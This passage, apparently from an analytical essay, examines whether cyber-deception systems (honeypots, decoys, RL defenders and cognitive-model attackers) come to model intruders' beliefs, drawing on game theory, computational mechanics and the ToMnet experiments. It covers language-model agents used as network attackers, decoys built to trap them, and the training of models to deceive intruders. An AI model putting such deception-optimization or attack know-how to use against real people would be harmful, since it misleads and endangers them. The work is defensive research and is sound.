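However, a decoy can earn a high reward without being believed. A honeypot can lengthen a session just by replying slowly. Kahlhofer and colleagues distinguish enticing decoys from conspicuous ones, which people may choose only because they are easy to find. Suspicion can also attract people, as it seems to have done with the forewarned participants in the Tularosa study. The program would keep a decoy that worked for any of these reasons. And when the visitor is a bot like the Mirai variant, a decoy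 may pass its checks without deceiving any person.

### Why a few numbers don't transfer

A bandit's power to deceive seems very limited. Its 0.65 applies to one file name on one network, with one kind of visitor. It doesn't help with writing a phishing email, faking a login page or even choosing between two new file names. The program can only select from options that somebody gave it, whereas a system that modeled people's beliefs might invent new ways to mislead them. Honeypots that learn a small table seem to have largely the same limits. Dowling and colleagues' 225 numbers might help against another bot that uses the same commands, but hardly anywhere else.

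The reply becomes weaker when the program has to take account of a long history. There are about 2.4 billion possible sequences of five commands drawn from 75, too many for a honeypot to learn a separate number for each. Designers can instead train a neural network to estimate $Q$ from the whole session, so that what it learns in one session affects its estimates in others. Intruders who become suspicious tend to leave, so tracking suspicion would help a network that is rewarded for long sessions. It could do this with a single internal quantity that rose with odd file dates or strange replies and lowered the estimated value of many actions. Whiten proposed this kind of shared state as a sign of mind-reading. The same quantity might also be useful for decoys the network had never seen.

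Using a neural network doesn't by itself mean that a decoy models the attacker. Var Naseri and colleagues describe QRASSH, a honeypot that uses a neural network with 57 states, which represent Linux commands, and five actions. If the current command is its only input, the network can produce at most 285 different values, one for each pair of command and action, so a table could replace it. The network would need some memory of the session to track the attacker's growing suspicion.

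A language model trained to write honeypot replies that prolong sessions would have such a memory. It could also compose new replies, and it would start with everything it had learned from human writing. To test whether the training had taught it something general about deceiving people, a defender could give it an unfamiliar task, such as designing a fake login page, and see whether it did better than the same model before the training.

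## Decoys optimized against simulated attackers

Trial and error on real intruders is slow, and each unconvincing decoy may reveal a honeypot. Defenders can instead train a defense against a simulated attacker millions of times, without losing data when a decoy fails.

Training a defense against a simulated attacker adds a second place to look for mental structure. The attacker may contain something like beliefs and goals, and so may the defense, but neither guarantees the other. A defense trained against an attacker that reasons carefully about which servers are fake might store a single number, while one trained against a short script might be a large neural network that learns to anticipate the script's next move. If the developers delete the simulated attacker after training, the finished product contains only what the defense learned.

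### Scripts with a plan

The simplest simulated attackers follow fixed rules. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes CAGE Challenge 2, a competition in which entrants built programs to defend a simulated factory network. It ran in CybORG, a simulator for training automated attackers and defenders. One scripted attacker, B-line, starts with a map of the network and takes the shortest route to the server that keeps the factory running. Another, Meander, starts without a map and tries to take over every machine in one part of the network before moving to the next.

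The designers supplied everything these scripts "believe" and "want". B-line's map functions as a true belief and Meander's list of discovered machines as a growing one, but the scripts use this information poorly. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found that 40 to 45% of the attempts to gain full control of a machine targeted machines the scripts already fully controlled.

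Decoys worked well against the simulated attackers. A defense can set up a decoy service in one turn, while the attacker's script usually needs at least two to detect that it is fake. Claypoole and colleagues report that decoys blocked up to 94% of the break-ins that would have given the attacker immediate full control, though they often led to more break-ins with limited access.

Some of the trained defenses adapted to the script they faced. One of them, a group of neural networks that vote on each action, mostly used a single type of decoy against the B-line script and a wide mixture against Meander. Other entries included a "selector" network that identifies the attacking script and hands control to a defense trained against it. The selector's output is an inference about which program is attacking, but it doesn't describe what that program takes to be true.

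A high score in this competition is poor evidence of insight into attackers. The winning entry relied much less on decoys. About 56% of its actions were attempts to remove the attacker from a machine, but only 0.26% of all its actions were attempts on a machine where removal could work. Kiely and colleagues also warn that a defense trained against just one attacker performs poorly against others.

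A script can still reflect much human behavior. *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for testing decoys on realistic networks, and one of its scripts recreates the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax. It infects web servers, finds database passwords on one of them and copies the data. The script records what particular people did, although nobody fitted it to a dataset. The choice of script also strongly affects the results. In the paper's tests, the same combination of decoys delayed attackers by 3% to 49%, depending on the attack strategy.

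### Attackers that learn from rewards

Designers can also specify a reward and let the attacker learn its own steps. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley, 2021) added decoys to a Microsoft simulator and tested four attackers on a small network with nine real machines. An attacker earned 1,000 points for taking over a machine and 5,000 for winning, and lost 100 the first time it touched a given decoy or honeypot. Two of the attackers learned by reinforcement learning, one using a table of values and the other a neural network. A third always tried any stolen password it had not yet used, and the fourth picked valid actions at random.

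| Attacker | Wins against decoys | Wins against honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Learns a table of values | 65% | 27% |
| Learns with a neural network | 59% | 19% |
| Picks actions at random | 59% | 19% |
| Tries every stolen password | 0% | 0% |

These figures are for decoys and honeypots near the start of the attacker's route. The honeypots hindered the attacker more because they contained many more fake passwords and links to try. The random attacker won about as often as the neural network, so an attacker in this game evidently gains little from a good picture of the network, let alone of the defender's intentions.

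The designers set the attackers' goals, including the goal of avoiding decoys. Walter and colleagues chose the 100-point penalty because touching a decoy alerts the defender, but their simulation had no active defender, so the penalty was the only consequence. The penalty also signaled to the learning attackers that they had just touched a fake, which a real intruder has to guess. Neither learner had a separate variable for the chance that a server is fake, so its values mixed belief with desire, like the scores Shi and colleagues used.

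Human preferences could enter this kind of simulation through the reward. Walter and colleagues hope to base future rewards on experiments with people, and *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) explores how to use data from human experts to estimate attackers' rewards. An attacker trained this way would still learn entirely inside the simulator, but its reward would be based on an estimate of what people pursue.

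Only the attackers could learn in this experiment, but in other work both sides do. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) mentions attackers trained by reinforcement learning in CybORG, and *Co-ADAM* trains an attacker and a defender together, so each has to keep adjusting to the other.

### Two thirds fake

When both sides keep adjusting, they may settle into an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve by changing its own. Suppose a defender fills a network with servers that all look alike, some real and some fake. An attacker gains 10 from breaking into a real one, loses 5 on a decoy, and gets nothing by leaving. The attacker can't tell the servers apart but knows the fraction $f$ that are fake, so the average gain from an attack is

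$$10(1-f) - 5f = 10 - 15f.$$

This is zero when $f$ is two thirds. If more than two thirds of the servers are fake, the attacker does better to leave. Decoys cost money, so the defender has no reason to go much above two thirds.

A defense can find this fraction without algebra by storing only the current percentage of fake servers. It could start with half of the servers fake, add one percentage point whenever the simulated attacker attacks, and subtract one whenever it leaves. After 17 attacks, the fraction reaches 67% and the attacker leaves. From then on, the fraction alternates between 66% and 67%.

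The attacker's preferences and uncertainty fix that number. This is the break-even rule for "payroll-backup" again, stated for fakes: with a gain of $V$ and a loss of $C$, the attacker stops when $f$ exceeds

$$\frac{V}{V+C}.$$

This assumes that the attacker cannot recognize a decoy. If the attacker had a test that exposed 80% of the decoys and never mistook a real server for one, they would skip the exposed decoys and risk losing 5 only on the rest. The average gain would be $10(1-f) - 5 \times 0.2f$, and the defender would need about 91% decoys to make the attacker leave.

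The stored fraction of decoys carries information about the attacker. An inspector who found 0.67 and knew how the game worked could conclude that the attacker gains about twice as much from a real server as it loses from a decoy, but the inspector would be supplying the theory. The number would be the same if the attacker gained 200 and lost 100, and the inspector couldn't tell from it whether a change came from what the attacker wants or from what the attacker can detect. If the loss from a decoy rose to 10, matching the gain from a real server, the right fraction would fall to one half. A program with separate variables for gain and loss could calculate this immediately, while the simple defense would have to lower its number gradually by trial and error. Editing that number changes how many decoys the defense sets up, but the defense makes no predictions about the attacker that the edit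 could change. By the criteria for a model of a mind, the defense is adapted to the attacker's mind but doesn't represent it.

The simulated attacker does much better on the same criteria and, unlike the defense, has mental structure in this example. It computes with separate values for $f$, $V$ and $C$. If an engineer gives it a false value of $f$, it acts on that value, as an agent with a mistaken belief would. If the engineer changes $V$, the fraction of fakes needed to deter it changes too.

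An optimization can also start with mental quantities but not keep them. Uz Zaman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Blending Honeypots into Production Networks*, study where to place honeypots among real computers. They describe each computer by the value the attacker sees in it and the attacker's estimate of the probability that it is a honeypot. But they also use this probability as the chance that the attacker will leave the computer alone, so one number represents both belief and behavior. Once they fix the order in which the attacker considers the computers, the attacker's values also drop out of the calculation.

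### Playing well without data about people

A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains, the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite two-player game of this kind, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result, and that the two guarantees meet exactly. If $A(x,y)$ is the attacker's average gain when the defender uses strategy $x$ and the attacker uses strategy $y$, and both may choose at random, then

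$$\min_x \max_y A(x,y) = \max_y \min_x A(x,y).$$

The left-hand side describes a cautious defender, who works out the most that any attacker could gain against each strategy and picks the strategy for which this is smallest. The calculation uses only the rules of the game and the payoffs. If the attacker's gains in the server example are the defender's losses, and two thirds of the servers are fake, an attacker who attacks every server breaks even on average, and so does one who decides by tossing a coin. A survey of real hackers could not improve this guaranteed limit on the attacker's gain, because the limit already covers everything they might do.

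The maximum over $y$ describes an attacker who knows the defender's strategy and responds perfectly. This attacker has an accurate belief about the fraction of fakes and a utility for each outcome, but doesn't forget anything, get tired or find the word "payroll" tempting. If a defensive program represents this attacker's beliefs and utilities separately, it contains a model of a mind, though not of a human one.

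In the server example, the defender's calculation seems to treat the maximum as only a worst case, much as an engineer designs a bridge for the strongest possible wind without attributing desires to the wind. The calculation never has to separate what the attacker believes from what is true. The comparison is less convincing for games in which a player can be wrong about the situation. Co-ADAM uses a signaling game, in which one player sends a signal and the other interprets it according to their beliefs about the sender. A solution to such a game usually has to include the receiver's beliefs as well as both players' strategies, and those beliefs can be false in a particular case.

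In Yang and Zhu's model, the defender plans ahead against a rational attacker. They add human biases only at a later stage, when the attack is under way. A designer could delete that stage and still have an attacker with beliefs and goals.

The ideal attacker's choices will still match people's some of the time, because people also avoid bad bets. But this overlap comes from the structure of the game, since the designer hasn't put in any facts about how people think.

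### Where the guarantee runs out

Real intrusions are not zero-sum. A thief might gain 10 by selling payroll records while the company loses 100 in fines and repairs. If the defender assumes that the attacker gains whatever the company loses, and that a decoy still costs the attacker 5, the formula gives $100/105$, or about 95% fakes, but the thief would leave at 67%. To avoid paying for the extra decoys, the defender has to find out what thieves gain, which is a fact about human preferences if the thieves are people.

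Many security games also assume that the attacker observes the defender's strategy before responding. Co-ADAM criticizes this assumption because real attackers don't fully know what defenders have committed to. For example, if most of the servers are fake, that won't deter an intruder who doesn't know it.

A cautious strategy also doesn't exploit predictable mistakes. Suppose some group of intruders gets nervous and leaves once half the servers are fake. A defender who knew this could make three of every six servers decoys instead of four. But the defender would need data about those intruders and would give up the guarantee, since a perfectly rational attacker would gain an average of 2.5 from each attack on the same network.

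### Attackers that make human mistakes

Experiments suggest that people often err in the other direction, by attacking too much. The best-studied case involves false warnings, which keep attackers away from real targets instead of luring them to fake ones. Cranford (2023) describes a company with too few analysts to watch every possible target of an insider attack. The company can send deceptive signals to make its coverage look wider, and researchers have proved that this works against perfectly rational attackers.

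The arithmetic for warnings is the same as for decoys. If an attacker gains 10 from an unwatched target and loses 5 on a watched one, warnings are worth heeding as long as at least two thirds of them are true. The defender can therefore send up to one false warning for every two true ones.

*Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (Gonzalez, 2020) reports that people who play the attacker in such a game attack far more often than perfect rationality predicts. The paper describes a simulated attacker that makes similar choices. It is based on instance-based learning, a theory of how people decide from experience, and runs in ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory and decision-making.

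*Modeling Human Behavior Part II* (2022) explains how a model of this kind works. It stores each past situation, the action taken and the outcome as a separate memory. When it faces a new choice, it estimates the outcome as an average over these memories, giving more weight to recent ones and to those that resemble the present. In a simplified version, a memory from $t_i$ rounds ago with outcome $x_i$ has weight $1/\sqrt{t_i}$, and the estimate is

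$$\frac{\sum_i x_i/\sqrt{t_i}}{\sum_i 1/\sqrt{t_i}}.$$

Suppose an attacker has ignored three warnings, losing 5 on each of two and gaining 10 on the other. The plain average is zero, which favors neither attacking nor staying away. But the recency-weighted estimate is about 1.6 if the gain came last, so the attacker ignores the next warning too, and about −1.2 if the gain came first, so the attacker backs off. A defender who tracks the order can predict which intruder will believe the next false warning.

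This attacker's memory comes from psychology and researchers have tested it against people, so it is a model of a human by any definition. But unlike the ideal attacker, which has explicit beliefs and no human psychology, the simplified version has no separate variable for the belief that a warning is true. Its estimate mixes how often attacks succeed with how much success is worth, as the reward learners' values did.

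Models of this kind have helped defenders in experiments. *Adaptive Cyber Deception* describes using such a model to tailor false warnings to each individual. The model predicted that people would obey these warnings more often than warnings designed for rational attackers, and experiments with people confirmed it. *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity* cites simulations by Veksler and Buchler in which defenses based on cognitive models stopped 10 to 50% more attacks than those based on standard game theory, though a simulation can only show this for attackers who resemble the model. In *A Cyber-War Between Bots*, Du, Prebot and colleagues (2023) found that a humanlike simulated attacker can be harder to defend against than an efficient script with a fixed plan.

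Aggarwal, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Decoys in Cybersecurity*, had 48 people attack a network of 40 machines, half of them honeypots. Participants gained 100 points for stealing a file from a real machine and lost 100 for stealing one from a honeypot. An ideal attacker who couldn't tell the machines apart would break even on average, and so would have no reason to prefer stealing or abstaining. Participants stole more from honeypots when the researchers disguised them as real machines than when the honeypots kept their usual giveaways. Disguising the real machines as honeypots as well made no further difference to how much participants stole from honeypots.

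### Language models as attackers

A language model can play the attacker without being fitted to data on intruders. The designer states the goal in the prompt, and the model's expectations about servers, passwords and file names come from its training text and what it finds on the network. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) contrasts such attackers with fixed scripts, which may keep attacking a decoy after selecting it. A language model can respond to signs of deception by reconsidering whether the machine is worth more effort. This resembles an agent revising a belief and then weighing the effort of continuing, but similar behavior doesn't reveal what happens inside the model.

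Results with decoys vary widely. In the tests by Singer and colleagues, language-model attackers spent 88 to 92% of their commands on decoy machines. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentSnare, a system that leads agents to a decoy machine that another language model simulates. Its developers reported that no attacker exploited the real target in three tries at each of 15 tasks.

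Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, got a very different result. A small model found a real key that the target had leaked by mistake, and used it to copy the protected records in six requests. It never touched the decoys nearby. Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a fake one that cut off anyone who used it. Another small model used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions and never reached the records. But it also failed to reach them in all 20 sessions when Ghifiardi removed the leak and planted nothing, so the decoy helped identify the attacker but prevented no additional thefts. The first result comes from one session for each arrangement of decoys, and much larger models may behave differently.

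In this case a person did the optimizing by redesigning the decoys. An automated defense could do the same over thousands of rounds, but it might adapt to one prompt rather than to language models in general. *Say Shibboleth* cites an attacker that identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt included specific clues, and 19% without them. A defense trained only against the version without clues could settle on decoys with flaws that the version with clues would detect.

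Using a language model as the attacker also brings human modeling back into the simulator, because the model learned from human writing, including what people keep in files called "payroll" and what they say when they suspect a trick. This is true even if no human intruder ever appears in the simulator, which is the kind of software-generated world that Kumar and Garrabrant suggested as a way to avoid modeling humans. If a designer tells the model to play a nervous beginner or a greedy professional, it explicitly imitates a person.

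How much of the simulated attacker's human-like behavior affects the defense depends on what the defense learns from the attacker's actions. If it only adjusts the fraction of fake servers, it may learn the same kind of single number as it would against the ideal attacker. If it learns which of 10,000 file names attract the most attacks, it will pick up many of the associations people make between words and valuable things, even though no person took part in its training.

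## When accurate prediction requires tracking what the attacker believes

A program that only ranks file names by popularity does not need to track what an attacker believes, however many human associations it picks up, but one that predicts what a particular intruder will do next, given everything that intruder has seen, may have to. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction with roots in statistical physics, specifies exactly what information such a program must store.

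### Which histories a predictor can merge

A session's history is everything in the log so far. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* points out that every prediction method divides the possible histories into groups and treats all the histories in a group alike. A one-step Markov chain, for instance, puts all histories that end in the same command together. The group is a summary of the history, and this summary is a sufficient statistic if it predicts the future as well as the whole history does. If $h$ is the history and $T(h)$ the summary, then

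$$P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid T(h)).$$

For example, someone predicting tosses of a possibly biased coin needs to know how many heads and tails have come up so far, but not their order.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, study the most economical summary of this kind. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same "causal state" exactly when they give every possible future the same probability:

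$$P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h').$$

One can prove that no other grouping of histories predicts better than the causal states. Any grouping that predicts equally well must separate every pair of histories that the causal states separate, so the causal states need the least memory.

This definition refers only to behavior. But if intruders act on their beliefs, histories that leave them with different beliefs will often lead to different actions, and an optimal predictor then has to distinguish those histories. If a difference in belief never affects an intruder's later actions, the smallest optimal predictor does not track it. An intruder who is 80% sure that a server is fake and one who is 95% sure may both leave immediately and never come back, in which case their histories belong to the same causal state.

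However, causal states don't match beliefs one to one. Two intruders with the same beliefs but different goals will usually be in different states. Intruders with different beliefs can also share a state. One who values the payroll files at 10 but has doubts and one who values them at 5 without doubts could be in the same state as long as the honeypot keeps its odd banner. They are in different states only if the banner might disappear, because their future behavior would then differ.

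### Ten signs on one server

Suppose an intruder thinks there is a 30% chance that a server is fake, then notices something that is four times as likely on a decoy as on a real server. The odds that it is fake rise from 3 to 7 to 12 to 7, so the intruder's belief rises to

$$\frac{12}{12+7} \approx 63\%.$$

Now suppose the intruder checks for ten such signs before deciding whether to open the server. Each appears on 40% of decoys and 10% of real servers, independently of the others. A sign that is present multiplies the odds by 4, and one that is absent multiplies them by $0.6/0.9$, or two thirds. If $k$ signs are present, the odds that the server is fake are

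$$\frac{3}{7} \times 4^k \times \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{10-k}.$$

A table with a separate prediction for every combination of the ten signs needs $2^{10}$, or 1,024, entries. But the odds depend only on how many signs are present, so the belief can take 11 values.

| Signs present | Intruder's belief that the server is fake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 62% |
| 4 | 91% |
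| 5 or more | over 98% |

The number of these 11 values a predictor needs depends on how the intruder chooses. If the chance of opening the server falls smoothly as the belief rises, as in quantal response, each value leads to a different prediction, so the predictor needs all of them. If the intruder always opens a server that is probably real and leaves one that is probably fake, and does nothing else we want to predict, the predictor needs only two states, one for up to two signs and one for three or more.

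When data is limited, a model that tracks the attacker's belief predicts better than a table with a separate entry for each combination of signs. Suppose the defender shows each of the 1,024 combinations to five intruders. The table's estimate for any one combination can easily be wrong by 20 percentage points. But 120 of the combinations have exactly three signs, and a model that tracks belief treats these alike, so it can estimate from 600 intruders, with a typical error of about 2 points. An eleventh sign would double the size of the table but add only one possible value to the belief. Limited memory also favors tracking the belief, because a network too small to store 1,024 separate answers can still add up signs.

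This also works if the signs have unequal weights. The belief could then take as many as 1,024 values, and there might be no histories to merge, but the model could still calculate the belief from a starting value and two numbers for each sign, one for its presence and one for its absence. The saving would come from the short rule rather than from having fewer states.

A model that just counts signs would do equally well here. It would fail only when something explains the signs away, as the message about the restored backup did.

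### What the model is told

The defender knows which servers are fake and can decide whether to tell the model. This choice affects what the model has to learn.

Suppose there is only one sign, again on 40% of decoys and 10% of real servers, and that intruders leave whenever they see it. A model trained on data that records which servers are decoys, but not which have the sign, will learn that intruders leave 40% of decoys and 10% of real servers. These figures are correct, but they make it look as though intruders can partly tell which servers are decoys. If the defender then removes the sign from every decoy, the model will still predict that intruders leave 40% of decoys, when they will leave none.

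A model that knows both facts can avoid this mistake, because the truth about the server adds nothing once the model knows what the intruder saw:

$$P(\text{leaves} \mid \text{sign}, \text{fake}) = P(\text{leaves} \mid \text{sign}).$$

To predict well, the model has to learn that intruders don't know which servers are fake, even though its own input includes that information. It can learn this only from a log that includes some decoys without the sign or some real servers with it. If the sign had appeared on every decoy and no real server, the sign and the server's being fake would have predicted the intruders' choices equally well.

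A model given only what the intruder saw can predict the intruder's actions directly from those observations. It can't confuse the defender's knowledge with the intruder's, because it has no access to the defender's. This makes success on the false-belief test with the moved payroll files less impressive, since the model is given only the old location. Its record of that location works like the intruder's belief, but it has no separate record of the true location to compare with it.

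To predict both the intruder's commands and the servers' replies, a model needs to track where the files are and where the intruder last saw them. Suppose the payroll files are on server A or server B, and the intruder last saw them on A or B. The intruder goes wherever they last saw the files, so predicting the next command requires only two states. The server's reply also depends on where the files are now. An intruder whose information is out of date will get an error message and start searching, while one whose information is current will start copying. All four combinations lead to different logs, so there are four causal states, and in two of them the intruder is mistaken about where the files are.

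Shalizi and Crutchfield make this point more generally. Two histories may lead to the same short-term future but different later ones. A model can merge them only if it predicts just the short term.

### When a predictor doesn't need beliefs

Tracking beliefs doesn't help predict scripts that ignore what they find. A script that opens every server on a list, for example, does the same thing whatever signs are present. On a log made up mostly of such sessions, a model also gains little overall accuracy by tracking the beliefs of the few people in it. If people account for 1% of sessions, and tracking their beliefs raises the accuracy of predictions about them from 60% to 90%, overall accuracy rises by 0.3 percentage points.

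Small datasets favor short rules, but a very small one may not contain enough evidence for the right rule. A model fitted to 50 sessions might settle on "leaves if anything looks odd", which is short and roughly correct. Shalizi and Crutchfield avoid this problem by assuming that the modeler knows the exact probabilities. They also assume that these probabilities don't change over time and that the model has no outside information. Defenders who keep changing their decoys, or who tell the model which servers are fake, violate these assumptions, so the proofs don't automatically apply. It still makes sense to merge histories with the same future.

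With plenty of data and memory, a model might keep the whole table, whose 1,024 entries would predict as well as the 11 values. An equally good predictor never merges two causal states, so each table entry would still identify the state and preserve the information about the intruder's belief. But the model wouldn't need any one variable that rises when the intruder becomes suspicious. The theory therefore specifies what information a good predictor must keep, but not in what form, so it doesn't rule out Block's objection to lookup tables, which is about form.

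A model can also do without tracking beliefs when its training data is narrow. If nobody ever moved the payroll files while an intruder was on the network, intruders who had listed the files were always right about their location. A model could then use the real location in place of the intruder's belief and make no mistakes until the first time a file moved. Nayebi (2026) makes the general point in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

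### Memory in imperfect predictors

Real predictors aren't optimal, but Nayebi proves a version of the results about optimal predictors that applies to imperfect ones. Suppose an intruder who gets an odd reply leaves 80% of the time if the file dates also looked wrong earlier, but only 20% of the time otherwise. A program that records whether the dates looked wrong can win 80% of its bets on whether the intruder will leave. A program that merges the two histories has to make the same bet in both, so it wins only half the time if the histories are equally common. More generally, a program that comes close enough to the best possible score can't often merge histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

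Even-odds bets don't require a precise estimate, because the right bet is the same whether the chance of leaving is 70% or 90%. Nayebi shows that bets at many different odds reveal how accurate a program's probabilities are. Fitting a model by maximum likelihood is more like betting at many odds, because the model's score depends on the exact probabilities it gives.

Nayebi describes the memory that such tasks require as "belief-like", but the term refers to the program's own estimate of its surroundings. The memory carries information about the *intruder's* belief only if that belief is why the two histories lead to different actions. If the actions differed because of the intruder's choice of hacking tool, the program would have to remember the tool to predict well.

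### Do the world-model theorems reach other minds?

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved related theorems about what capable agents must learn. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it keeps making good decisions when its environment changes in many different ways. A causal model describes what influences what and how strongly. The theorem covers prediction tasks, and the model has to include hidden variables that affect how well the agent's decisions turn out. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment with hidden effects. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor needs to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect each other.

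Richens and Everitt don't discuss other agents' beliefs, but an intruder's belief could be a hidden variable of this kind, since signs affect it and it affects the action that the program has to predict. Suppose a rumor that the network contains decoys raises the intruder's starting belief that a machine is a decoy from 30% to 60%. A single sign that is four times as likely on a decoy as on a real machine then raises the belief to 86% instead of 63%. A program with a variable for the belief could adjust its starting value and recalculate, while one with fixed links from signs to actions would have to change every link.

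The theorem's conditions are hard to meet, though. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, which would include changes that set the intruder's belief directly. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer kinds of change to learn less complete causal models. The theorem also takes its list of variables as given. It implies that the program must model the intruder's belief if that belief is on the list, but a list of only signs and actions supports conclusions only about signs and actions, and only if no unlisted variable influences two of them.

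*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents that act on their environment, as a program that places decoys does. It proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals with several steps must have learned how its actions change the environment. The proof also shows how to extract this knowledge from the agent's choices. For example, a tester could let the program choose between two goals: that an action has a certain result at most $k$ times in a series of attempts, or that it has the result more than $k$ times. The value of $k$ at which the program switches goals reveals its estimate of the result's probability.

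If the true probability is $P$, the agent can pursue up to $n$ goals in sequence, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, then the error in the extracted probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $n = 101$, this is about 7 percentage points for a perfect agent and 10 for an agent that is half as successful as it could be. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that pursue only immediate results don't need such a model. A program rewarded only for whether the next intruder opens a file is close to that case. Most honeypots that learn from rewards are also outside the theorem's scope, because they pursue one fixed aim and can't be given another. A language model that runs a honeypot and follows instructions comes closer to being within it.

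The larger obstacle is that this theorem assumes the agent can see the complete state of its environment, which would have to include the intruder's belief. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that assumption fails if an intruder leaves for good.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything and that act partly at random. The extension applies to goals about the hidden state itself, such as "make the intruder believe that the server is real", rather than goals about what the defender can observe, such as "keep the intruder typing for 20 commands". Cifuentes notes that if all the goals are about observations, an agent can be optimal without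 knowing the world that produces them.

Defenders can normally reward a program only for what they observe, so the theorem gives little reason to think that a honeypot trained on real intruders must model their beliefs. The case is stronger for a defense trained against a simulated attacker, because the designer can read a belief stored in the simulator and reward the defense for changing it. Even then, the theorem would show only that somebody could reconstruct a model of the belief from the defense's choices. Richens and colleagues do not claim that an agent uses such a model to plan, and it would require experiments on the trained network to find out whether it stores the belief as a distinct variable.

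## What networks trained to predict behavior have been found to represent

Experiments are needed to find out what a particular network has learned, because the theory of optimal prediction covers only what a good predictor must remember. Researchers can check whether a network's predictions allow for an agent's mistakes. They can also try to read the agent's beliefs or goals from the numbers inside the network, then change those numbers to see whether the predictions change as they should. Simulated agents are easiest to use for this because their designers know what each one has seen and what its goal is.

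### Objects that move out of sight

In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict the behavior of agents that were not in its training data. ToMnet has three parts. One summarizes how an agent behaved in earlier mazes, and another summarizes what it has done so far in the current maze. The third uses both summaries and the current state of the maze to predict what the agent will do next. The researchers called the second part the "mental state net", but in the main experiments they trained the network only on behavior, without labels for what any agent believed or wanted.

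The agents were also neural networks. Each one moved around an 11-by-11 grid with walls, where it had to reach a star and then collect its favorite among four colored objects. It could see only two squares in each direction but remembered what it had seen. When it stepped on the star, the four objects had a 10% chance of instantly changing places. ToMnet's input always showed the whole grid, including the objects' actual positions.

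ToMnet's task is close to the case of the payroll files that a defender moves after an intruder has listed them. Like the defender, ToMnet has current information and has to predict an agent whose information may be out of date.

The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 agents and tested it on 40 others. Each group came from only ten trained networks, because they made four agents out of each network by changing which object it preferred. The agents in each group were therefore less varied than 40 separately trained networks would have been.

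For the main test, the researchers built mazes in which an agent saw its favorite object, walked away from it to reach the star, and then had to decide whether to turn back. If the objects swapped places within the agent's view, it became much less likely to turn back. A swap out of view did not affect its next move. ToMnet predicted both results.

ToMnet's predictions were less accurate in ordinary mazes, where the researchers compared them with and without a swap at many distances. It correctly predicted that nearby swaps would affect the agent's behavior more, but it also predicted some effect from swaps the agent couldn't have seen, so it had learned only roughly where the agent's view ended.

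The researchers were most surprised that ToMnet showed the same pattern even when no object had moved during its training. A network could have made correct predictions on all of that training data by relying on the objects' real positions. An attacker model trained on data from a computer network where files never move might still predict an attacker's behavior correctly after somebody moves one, though ToMnet shows only that this is possible.

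### What an unchanged prediction shows

The result without swaps could be explained without assuming that the network keeps any record of what the agent remembered. Even in a maze where nothing moves, an agent walks past objects that it can't see. A network could learn from this that distant objects have little effect on an agent's next move, and so correctly predict that the agent won't react to a distant swap.

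ToMnet also predicted that an unseen swap would change the agent's path later, when the agent returned and found its favorite object gone. A network that simply ignored distant objects would not predict this change, so the result is evidence against that explanation.

The other finding comes from a related experiment with a wider mix of agents, some of which had no memory or couldn't see the maze. Rabinowitz and colleagues measured the probability that ToMnet gave to the move an agent actually made. It was typically 48% with both summaries and 33% with neither. A random guess among the five possible moves would give 20%. When they swapped the summaries of current behavior between agents, the probability fell to 30%, slightly worse than with no summaries. ToMnet was therefore using something specific to each agent's recent history.

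Passing the main test still doesn't require a full concept of belief. A rule that agents return to wherever they last saw an object would be enough, as would the minimal theory of mind. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023) describes a harder version in which the agent gets hidden information over several steps, so the observer must track those steps to infer what the agent believes. This takes more memory, but the agent's belief still comes only from what it has seen itself.

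### Goals, and a habit nobody had noticed

Goals were easier to find inside ToMnet than beliefs were. In a simpler experiment, the agents could see the entire maze, and each had its own reward for every object. The researchers limited ToMnet's summary of each agent's past to two numbers and plotted them as a point. Agents with the same favorite object landed near each other, even when ToMnet had been trained to predict only an agent's next move, not its favorite object.

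With more complicated agents, a summary of two numbers was too small for good predictions. A summary of eight numbers worked, but the researchers couldn't see any structure in it. After they added a penalty for each bit of information in the summary, two of the numbers distinguished the three kinds of agent, two more distinguished the agents' favorite objects, and the other four carried no information.

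The eight numbers presumably held information about goals before the penalty too, since the predictions depended on it, but nobody could read it by looking at them. If someone inspects an attacker model and finds nothing that looks like a goal, that is therefore weak evidence that the model contains no information about goals.

In the same summary, the agents without memory formed two groups that the researchers hadn't known about. Some explored a maze by following the wall on their left and others by following the wall on their right, which is a difference in habit rather than in goals or beliefs. A network trained on honeypot logs could likewise separate intruders neatly by something that has little to do with what they want, such as the order in which a tool scans a list of servers.

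### Reading a belief from a network

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal numbers. If $h$ is the list of those numbers at some moment, a simple probe for whether an intruder takes a server to be fake is

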